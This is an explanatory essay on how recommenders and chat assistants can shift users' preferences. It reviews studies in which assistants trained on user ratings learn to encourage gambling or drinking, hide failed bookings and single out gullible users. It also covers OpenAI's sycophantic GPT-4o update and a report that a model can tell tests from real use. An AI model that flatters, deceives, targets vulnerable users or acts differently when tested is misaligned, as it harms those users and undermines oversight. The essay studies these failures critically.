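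In Kalra's experiment, among people who had seen the smallest share of toxic posts beforehand, those with the normal feed saw 10 in a month and those with a random feed saw 13. Among people who had seen the largest share, those with the normal feed saw 38 and those with the random feed saw about half as many. The platform produced the random feed by giving each person a made-up set of tastes close to the average user's, so everyone got something like an average person's feed. If that feed were the baseline, and someone who had avoided toxic posts acquired a taste for them, the penalty would count the change as safe as long as an average feed would have had the same effect.

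People can also leave a platform. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users have to pick something at every step, but the users in Kalra's study spent 35% less time on the platform, and those who had seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other apps. If one company's recommender disappeared, many of its users would switch to a competitor's, so the tastes they developed "without the recommender" would be partly shaped by that competitor's recommender.

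A recommendation algorithm can influence even a chronological feed, although people choose whom to follow. After seven weeks on X's algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed off it. Initial preferences have the same weakness if the company first measures them after someone has used the platform for years. Carroll and colleagues try to avoid this by estimating what people liked when they joined, but another app may already have shaped those tastes.

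### Shifts that people welcome

A person may be glad that a recommender changed their tastes. Suppose someone likes pop music, and both jazz and angry political rants are at right angles to their tastes. The table shows the reward the penalised recommender would get from an item in four situations, with all three scores weighted equally.

| What the person likes now and chooses | Current tastes | Initial tastes | "Natural" tastes | Total |
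|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop, as before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Jazz, which they would have discovered anyway | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Jazz, only because of the recommender | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Angry rants, only because of the recommender | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The "natural" baseline helps in the second row. Kasirzadeh and Evans worry about a user who becomes interested in politics on their own but isn't shown political articles because the recommender relies on an outdated model of their tastes. With only the initial-tastes baseline, recommending jazz to the second person would score no higher than recommending pop they no longer like. Adding the natural baseline makes jazz score higher, provided the person would have discovered it with a random feed.

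It doesn't help the third person, who would never have come across jazz without the recommender. The penalty is as large for their new taste as for a new taste for angry rants, so the recommender gets the most reward by leaving them with pop. Yet a large part of a good recommender's job is to introduce people to things they wouldn't have found alone.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the penalty will block some harmless changes, and say they don't want a system that actively keeps people's tastes static. They suggest that a company treat a large departure from the baselines as a reason to investigate. That seems sensible when someone reviews each case and can tell a new taste for jazz from a new taste for rants. But when the penalty is part of training, the recommender learns to avoid causing either change before anyone has reviewed it.

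Asking people how they like the result wouldn't settle every case either. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, adding balanced news reduced hostility between the parties by 0.044 SD and lowered people's ratings of their experience by 0.068 SD. Some participants might welcome being less hostile but still dislike the feed that caused the change.

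## An assistant trained on its users' approval

Companies get users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free, and training a chat assistant on them should help it do what users want. But the assistant can also earn a thumbs-up by telling people what they hope to hear or by hiding a mistake. To find out how far this could go, Williams and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users.

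### The training loop

The main experiments start with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to avoid harmful replies. Each round of training has five steps.

1. The model replies to 160 simulated users.
2. A second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The ten conversations with the best ratings count as thumbs-up and the ten with the worst as thumbs-down. The rest are ignored.
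4. The researchers adjust the model towards the first ten and away from the last ten with a method called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which doesn't need users to compare two replies side by side.
5. The adjusted model starts the next round, until the ratings stop rising.

A third model wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations, so the assistant couldn't succeed by memorising them. The conversations came from four settings.

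| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something they were tempted to do, such as drinking or gambling | Encourage it |
| Booking | Hearing nothing about an error, although the booking tool always failed | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on actions | A good experience after trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
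| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

The original model would almost never have written this, yet harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. Small differences between replies may explain how. Suppose most of the first replies discourage gambling, but a few are slightly more indulgent and get slightly better ratings. Those few reach the top ten, so the next model is a little more indulgent, and its most indulgent replies reach the next top ten.

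### Finding the 2%

In these first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for booking, since users could not see that the tool had failed, but many people in a therapy conversation would prefer an uncomfortable truth. For the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues therefore mixed "gameable" users, who rated harmful encouragement highly, with users who rated good advice highly.

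Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An example with invented ratings shows why training favours this behaviour.

| What the assistant does | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
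| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average rating by only 0.08, but the training loop uses the replies with the most extreme ratings. With 160 users, about three would be gameable, and a rating of 9 from one of them could put a harmful reply in the top ten.

The model could recognise these users because each conversation came with background notes, like an assistant's memory of earlier chats. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Since this comes close to labelling them, the researchers also tried subtler cues:

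- **Clear hints in the message, without notes.** The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- **Faint hints in the message.** It struggled to tell users apart when it could reply only once, but had no trouble with two replies.
- **Identical openings.** Only the user's later messages could give them away. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
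- **Favourite colour.** Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned this faster than it had learned to use the notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

Half of the users in these follow-up experiments were gameable, which makes weak cues much more useful than they would be if gameable users were rare. With the ratings in the table, encouraging a user gives a higher expected rating once the probability that they are gameable exceeds 60%. If half of all users are gameable, a cue that is 1.5 times as common among them as among other users is enough to reach 60%, but if 2% are, the cue has to be about 74 times as common. The experiments show that a model can find a tiny minority from a strong cue and can use faint or arbitrary cues when gameable users are common, but not that it can find a tiny minority from faint cues.

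### Why average scores miss it

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained models standard tests of toxicity and **sycophancy** (excessive agreement or flattery). The sycophancy tests measured, for instance, whether a model changed its answer to a quiz question when the user suggested a wrong one, or praised a poem more when the user claimed to have written it. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored about the same as before training.

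A quiz question gives no sign that the user is gullible, so it doesn't trigger the targeted behaviour. Even a test on typical users could easily miss it. If a model harms only the 2% of users who are gameable, its average rate of harm is 2%, and a test with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including none of them.

Targeting can't be the whole explanation, though, because models trained entirely on gameable users often passed these tests too. But their bad behavior spread to other situations. For example, a model trained to give advice on actions also lied about bookings. The tests seem to have measured the wrong thing, since a model may give the right answer in a quiz and still encourage someone to gamble.

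Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly. When the researchers let a trained model write private notes before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. In some notes it openly planned to manipulate or deceive the user for their own benefit, but a monitor looking for malicious intent would rarely have found any.

### Safety data and a judge

The researchers tried two main repairs. The first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of good and bad replies. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on those tests could have concluded that the repair had worked.

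The second repair used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried giving the judge a simple instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried using the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

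In the booking setting, the filtered model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception, but it still let many of these replies through.

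In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline replies that the judge had accepted. A filter limits which replies the model can learn from, but among those replies, the ratings still favour the ones closest to being rejected.

### How much depends on the simulation

No real person rated any of these replies, so training may have exploited errors in the simulated users. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give similar ratings. That defence is reasonable for therapy talk but weaker for advice on actions, where they admit it was unrealistic for harmful choices to lead reliably to good experiences.

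The conversations were also short, with one or two replies from the assistant. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce much more harm. The same behaviour emerged in the Gemma-2 models, but the largest of these has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is still small for a commercial assistant.

Larger models may be safer or more dangerous, depending on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of three of these settings, where half of the users were gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others. This gap shrank with model size in therapy talk (a correlation of −0.84) but grew with size in advice on actions (0.81) and in political questions (0.72).

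In the therapy setting, the model was told that it was a therapist and that certain users were vulnerable, and larger models responded with more care. In the advice setting, the model had to recognise gameable users from how much their messages sought validation, and larger models were better at that. When Eshuijs and colleagues cast the advice model as a therapist, the link between size and harm disappeared. It nearly reversed, as in the therapy setting, only when they also described the users' vulnerability openly and removed the differences in writing style.

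Safety training offered some protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it targeted gameable therapy users about as much as the smallest safety-trained models did. The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several replies to the same message, so a model could learn only from replies it already tended to write. Williams and colleagues picked the highest-rated replies from a large pool, which gives a rare harmful reply a better chance of entering the training data.

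### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

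The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. This assessment fits Williams and colleagues' argument but doesn't isolate the ratings as the cause, since OpenAI didn't report the effect of the other changes alone.

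OpenAI's checks failed much as the checks in the simulations had. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. Those responses included the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had used in training, so they were a poor way to detect that the model had learned to please people too much.

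OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help when people later regret taking an assistant's advice. But in Carroll and colleagues' simulations, the recommender with the longer horizon moved people's tastes further than the myopic one. An assistant could also keep its users satisfied for years by making them depend on it.

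### What real users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI classifiers to look for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, lead them to hand over their moral judgements, or make them act against their own values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, but at that rate a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

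In a separate set of rated conversations, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average when one of these risks was present. Conversations in which someone seemed to have actually adopted a false belief were also rated above average. Those in which people had acted against their own values were rated much lower, probably because many of those people expressed regret. So people may give a thumbs-down when they notice harm, but they can still give a thumbs-up to harm they don't notice, like the false booking confirmations in the simulation.

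These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Companies also don't have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They gave an assistant prompts designed to elicit harmful replies and used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. The chosen replies were about as likely to create these risks as replies picked at random. The preference model therefore didn't favour risky replies as strongly as the thumbs-up data suggested, but it didn't filter them out either.

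About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, so the cues a model would need to target vulnerable people are present in real conversations. The risks were more common when people were vulnerable, but this doesn't show that Claude targets them, because they may ask for different things. To test for targeting, researchers would have to send the same request with and without signs of vulnerability.

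### Does flattery change people's judgement?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

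In the study's most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to a disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also said they were 13% more likely to use the AI again.

Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took the person's side with one that criticised them, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. The study didn't include a neutral AI, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement.

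Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared talking to an AI with not talking to one. Their 1,500 participants made choices from a set of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Before each choice, they said which way they were leaning. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported that leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to push people further apart.

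Conlon and Schwardmann think useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery. A more sycophantic version did less to bring people together, but it left them no further apart than having no AI did. This is good evidence that an agreeable assistant can still improve decisions. The finding may not carry over to personal conflicts, where the assistant knows only what one side has told it.

Effects on relationships could take longer to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. People who used a sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became nearly as inclined to ask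 the AI for advice as to ask friends and family, but they did not spend less time with other people.

The evidence on heavy use is harder to interpret because lonely people may use chatbots more. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which people who chose to use a chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The type of chatbot the researchers assigned made no significant difference.

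### How much flattery do users want?

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose it mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, rather than for the quality of its advice. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic version of an assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

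Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help reconcile these results. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to be accurate, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the default. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. In studies with about 400 people, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default, and the version they talked to had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions.

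On average, people seem to mark an assistant down for contradicting them more than they reward it for extra flattery. Training on average approval might therefore produce assistants that agree with users about as much as current ones do. But a minority of users could still reward much more agreement, and an assistant that recognised them could flatter them more without losing anyone else's approval.

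### How current models do

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Their own AI was about average. But an average model still agrees with users considerably. For example, in Naveed and Fain's tests, the default version of GPT-5.4-mini took the user's side on 71.7% of questions about research in language technology. Instructing it to be accurate reduced this to 54.8%.

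Anthropic says it has reduced sycophancy in its models. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. It also found that Sonnet 5 can largely tell tests from real use, though so far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. If those effects grew, a good test score would be weaker evidence of how the model treats real users.

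Other researchers are testing for manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in which people in the United States, Britain and India talked with a model about public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics separately from how much it changed what people believed and did. This should catch tactics that a quiz would miss, but if a model manipulated only a few kinds of people, the experiments would catch it only if they included those people.

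### Compliant users and yielding drivers

An assistant that targets gameable users resembles a car that cuts in only on drivers it expects to brake. Both systems gain from influence only when they can tell individuals apart. In the earlier example, the planner cut in only once it could tell attentive drivers from distracted ones. With the ratings in this section's table, an assistant that couldn't tell users apart would score highest by giving everyone good advice. Telling people apart also makes the system look better on average, because the car avoids cutting in on drivers who might crash into it and the assistant avoids targeting users who would complain.

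Both systems can also learn a person's type from their reactions. Sadigh and colleagues' car did this deliberately when it edged over to test a driver. The assistant sorted users with faint cues much better when it had a second reply, but Williams and colleagues did not show that it chose its first reply to test the user.

The car cuts in on attentive drivers, who can protect themselves by braking, and leaves more room for distracted ones. In therapy conversations, by contrast, the assistant gave harmful advice to the users least able to resist it. Those users also risk more than the drivers do, because they may lose their savings or their job by following the assistant's encouragement, while braking may delay a driver by a few seconds.

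The assistant also loses less from a wrong guess than the car does. With the earlier payoffs, the car needs a probability above 95% that a driver will brake, because a wrong guess means a crash. The assistant in the table needs a probability of only 60% that a user is gameable, because a wrong guess just means a bad rating. It can therefore score higher by giving harmful advice even if some of the people who receive it never wanted it. When openings were identical, it gave such advice in 20% of conversations with users who were not gameable.

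Drivers who have to brake usually notice and dislike it, and in Sagheb and colleagues' experiments they learned to stop yielding. A gameable user instead gives the assistant a thumbs-up, which trains it to repeat the behaviour. A penalty like the one for discourteous cars wouldn't help if the company measured harm to the user by that same rating, because the thumbs-up would count as a benefit. The company would need some other judgement, such as what the user thinks a month later, and would have to decide which judgement should count.

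Targeting is easier to test for in a car than in an assistant. An engineer can put attentive and distracted drivers in front of the same car and compare what it does. A tester can also send an assistant the same request from users with different backgrounds. Williams and colleagues did this by changing only a user's character traits. But the tester has to know which details to change, and in one of their experiments the detail that mattered was whether the user liked red or blue.

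## Whether changing an action differs from changing a preference

A driver who brakes for a car that cuts in still wants what they wanted before, and can later judge by those same preferences that the car made their journey worse. Someone whose feed has gradually changed their politics may say that the feed did them good, but they are judging it by preferences that it helped to produce, so their approval is weaker evidence that the influence was good.

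This is a practical problem for developers, because most of the remedies so far rely on somebody's evaluation of the outcome. The courtesy penalty uses the driver's cost function, and a chat assistant's training uses the user's rating. If a system can change that evaluation, the developer has to decide whether to use the old one, the new one or some mixture.

### A model in which evaluations can change

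Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues extend this to a **dynamic-reward Markov decision process**, in which the person's evaluations can change as well. The probabilities now cover both the next state of the world and the person's next state of mind:

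T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the system's action, and θ is the person's state of mind, as before. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can receive different scores.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer can't avoid this complication by treating θ as one more fact about the world and keeping a single reward function that depends on it. In their view, that function either scores each moment by the person's evaluation at that moment, which is itself a debatable choice, or leaves open which evaluation to use.

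Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to disliking the theories if the system then does nothing.

| Who is rating | Showing conspiracies | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob thinks at that step. The first time it shows him conspiracies, his preferences have not yet changed, and he rates it −100. He rates every later showing 100. Over H steps, the system gets 100H − 200 by always showing him conspiracies and 10H by doing nothing.

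| Steps | Always showing conspiracies | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps onwards, the system scores higher by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The old Bob objects to every showing equally, because he wouldn't want to see conspiracy content even if he came to believe in it. The new Bob objects just as strongly when the system does nothing. Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this **normatively ambiguous**, meaning no single policy is best by every evaluation the person could come to have.

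The case for converting Bob, who loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step, assumes that a point from the old Bob is worth the same as a point from the new one. In another of the paper's examples, a person at first rates inaction 5 and influence 0. Once influenced, they rate inaction 25 and influence 20, so they prefer inaction by 5 points both before and after. Yet over ten steps, a system that uses their ratings at each step gets 185 points by influencing them nine times and then stopping, compared with 50 for doing nothing. The person may be happier after the change or may just have become more generous with points, and the ratings alone don't show which.

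### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give the system. In the third column, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Objective | Whose evaluation it uses | What happens to Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converted, given three or more steps | Rewards changing people so that they give higher ratings |
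| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Converted, even in one step | Allows any influence that the person ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone | Holds people to old views, or makes them unhappy in pursuit of old wishes |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones the person would have had if the system had done nothing | Left alone | Can't help people improve on those evaluations, and may still cause unwanted changes |
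| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how their evaluations develop | Left alone | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | Left alone | Misses delayed harm, such as the trust lost through clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still change the person |
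| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |

Real-time reward and final reward resemble systems already in use. Carroll and colleagues match real-time reward to recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, because each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. They match final reward to the usual way of training chat assistants on human ratings, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. These matches are loose, since the chat assistant training looks more like myopic reward if a whole reply counts as a single step.

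Using a person's initial preferences as the reward seems safer because the system gains nothing by changing those preferences. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he signs up, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories and draws him back in if he loses interest. Asking for his preferences again later may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same.

Later wishes should not always take priority, though. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her initial evaluation favours refusing, and her current one favours ordering. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly. She would then be truly satisfied, although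 her earlier self might be horrified.

### The poet who dislikes being a poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He hasn't pursued this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike it.

Suppose the ambitious Derek gives 10 points to each year spent as a poet and 0 to any other year, while Derek the poet gives −10 to each year of writing. Ten years of poetry are worth 100 by his initial evaluation and −100 by his evaluation as a poet. An assistant that serves his initial wishes makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him for as long as it can, even though this moves him away from the preferences it is serving.

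The "natural" baseline doesn't prevent this. Without the assistant, Derek would never have become a poet and would have kept his ambition, so his natural evaluation also gives each year of poetry 10 points. The recommender penalty from the 2022 paper, which in effect adds up current, initial and natural evaluations with equal weight, also fails. A year of poetry scores −10 + 10 + 10 = 10 and any other year scores 0, so the system would still make him a poet. The penalty works when a system would gain by making someone easier to please, but Derek becomes harder to please.

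The assistant's behaviour isn't obviously wrong. Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and many people make the same choice about their work. The case against the assistant gets stronger as the years pass. Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable to keep someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal that person no longer has.

### Why requiring agreement can mean doing nothing

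The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, avoids having to choose between evaluations. It allows a policy π only if the policy is **unambiguously desirable**, meaning that every evaluation the person could come to have rates it at least as high as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every θ the person could reach

EU_θ is the expected total reward according to R_θ. From the policies that pass, the system picks a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one evaluation without being worse by another.

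This can permit a lot of influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, and in either case would think that staying stuck was the worst outcome. The assistant can therefore encourage either career.

For Bob, however, the rule leaves only inaction. By his old evaluation, each showing of conspiracies scores 110 points less than doing nothing, and no gain by his new evaluation can make up for that. The new Bob rates inaction at −100 a step, but he can't rule it out, because the rule compares every other policy with inaction. The rule therefore favours the status quo, even when one version of the person strongly dislikes it.

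Agreement also becomes harder to reach as the number of possible states of mind grows. If each one independently has a 90% chance of favouring an action, the chance that all of them favour it is about 35% with ten states of mind and about 0.5% with fifty. Real evaluations overlap a good deal, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty. But the rule counts every state of mind the system could bring about, however unlikely, and a single unfavourable one blocks the action.

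The rule would cause trouble on the road too, because it blocks ordinary impositions as well as changes in what people want. A driver who has to brake for a car that cuts in has a single, unchanging evaluation, under which the merge is worse than inaction. A car that followed the rule could therefore never make anyone brake for the car's own benefit, as if its courtesy penalty had infinite weight.

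It also blocks some changes that many people would welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI personal trainer considers nudging her to work out. She rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates nudges 100 and being left alone −100, even for times when she is tired. Bob's ratings are the same. Some people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the ratings must treat them alike. To tell them apart, the designer needs information the ratings don't contain, such as how each change comes about.

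Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no definitive way to say what is best for someone whose preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of what is best.

### Being glad afterwards

Philosophers have faced the same problem with **nudges**, which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any. For example, a cafeteria might list its healthiest dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person would judge themselves better off afterwards, given time to reflect and all the relevant evidence.

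This test works badly when the nudge changes what the person values. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) shows this with an example about adoption. Someone prefers a life without children, but knows from talking to parents that if they adopted, they would love the child and come to prefer life as a parent. The government nudges them to adopt, and afterwards they are glad that it did. The nudge passes the test, but Pettigrew thinks it shouldn't, because the government pushed the person towards a goal they didn't have.

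A natural fix is to require the person's approval both before and after. That rules out the nudge to adopt and the conversion of Bob. It also stops the assistant from making Derek a poet, because he would approve beforehand but not afterwards. Carroll and colleagues present unambiguous desirability as a more general version of this test, for systems that act over many steps. Pettigrew sees a problem with simply asking twice and turns to a theory in which people also give some weight to the values they hold at other times.

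Asking people both before and after their preferences change also has a drawback. Parents who never wanted children are often glad they had them, and a rule that always gives the earlier self a veto would make it wrong for anyone else to encourage such a change. That rule may be right for a government or a company, but it seems too strict for a friend who talks someone into trying an evening class.

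### A difference in kind or in degree?

On one view, changing a preference differs in kind from changing an action, because it changes the standard for judging the influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment only means satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want. A company can learn from drivers' complaints that its cars cut in too often. But if a recommender makes people want what it shows them, their complaints may stop even if their earlier objections were sound.

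On the other view, the two differ only in degree, because what people do affects what they come to prefer. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call preference change an "externality" of systems that change behaviour. A driver who makes room for pushy cars every day may become someone who likes leaving room. If that happened, no single encounter would be the point where steering the driver's actions became changing their preferences.

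The two are also hard to separate in data. *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022) points out that when a system repeatedly learns from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to act in ways that suit its objective. For example, a music service's predictions may improve every month because it is learning its listeners' tastes or because those tastes are becoming more alike.

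The second view is convincing about how preferences often change, but repetition can't be what distinguishes changing a preference from changing an action. Adopting a child once can change a parent's values for good, and a driver can brake for pushy cars for twenty years and resent it every time. Judging the influence depends on whether the person's evaluation has changed, however many steps that took. When it has, their later approval is no longer an independent check on the influence. The first view is right about this, though it doesn't follow that changing a preference is always worse than changing an action.

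### A brake, a habit, a click and a vote

Four examples show how many other things vary besides the standard. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features that definitions of manipulation tend to draw on:

- **Incentive:** the behaviour earns the system more reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system acts as though it were reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves its objective.
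- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the person would have been better off without the system's action.

There is no agreed way to measure any of them, and the paper doesn't settle which are essential to manipulation.

| | Forced brake | Driver grown timid | Click on a misleading headline | Changed political view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard changed? | No | Perhaps | Slightly, if at all | Yes, if values changed as well as beliefs |
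| Incentive | Yes, to open a gap | If the planner counts later encounters | Yes, to get the click | If the new view increases engagement |
| Intent | Yes, for an influence-aware planner | Often a side effect | Likely, if the system ranks posts by predicted clicks | Hard to establish |
| Covertness | Low | High, because the change is gradual | Partial | High |
| Harm | A few seconds, or a crash | Lasting caution, perhaps stress | A wasted minute, or much worse | Disputed |

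Forcing the driver to brake involves an incentive and intent, but it is hardly covert, because the driver can see the car coming over. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person notices but doesn't agree to is coercion rather than manipulation. They cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, which fits a driver who must brake or crash.

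The timid driver is the hardest of the four to classify. Suppose cars have cut in on a driver so often that the driver now leaves a large gap everywhere. This may be only a change in belief, in which case the driver expects cars to cut in and would close the gap after learning that they had stopped doing so. Or the driver may have come to dislike being near any car, even one known to stay in its lane, which is a change in preference. The evidence of changed driving habits doesn't distinguish between the two, because the experiments mostly measured gaps and speeds. A researcher could distinguish them by convincing drivers that the cars would no longer cut in, then checking whether the drivers returned to their old gaps.

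The answer would affect how a courteous car drives. With the earlier payoffs and a courtesy weight of 2, cutting in scores 5 − 6 = −1, so the car waits. If years of giving way have made the driver mind braking less, so that they lose only 1 instead of 3, cutting in scores 5 − 2 = 3, and the car goes ahead. It would then be taking advantage of a change that earlier cars had caused. If the driver had instead become more frightened of close cars, the car would wait more often. Either way, the distinction between changing an action and changing a preference applies within driving, and doesn't simply separate cars from recommenders.

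The line between changing an action and changing a preference isn't perfectly sharp. A click usually leaves a person's tastes as they were, but in the 2024 paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline disillusions the user with the recommendations, so they evaluate the next one differently.

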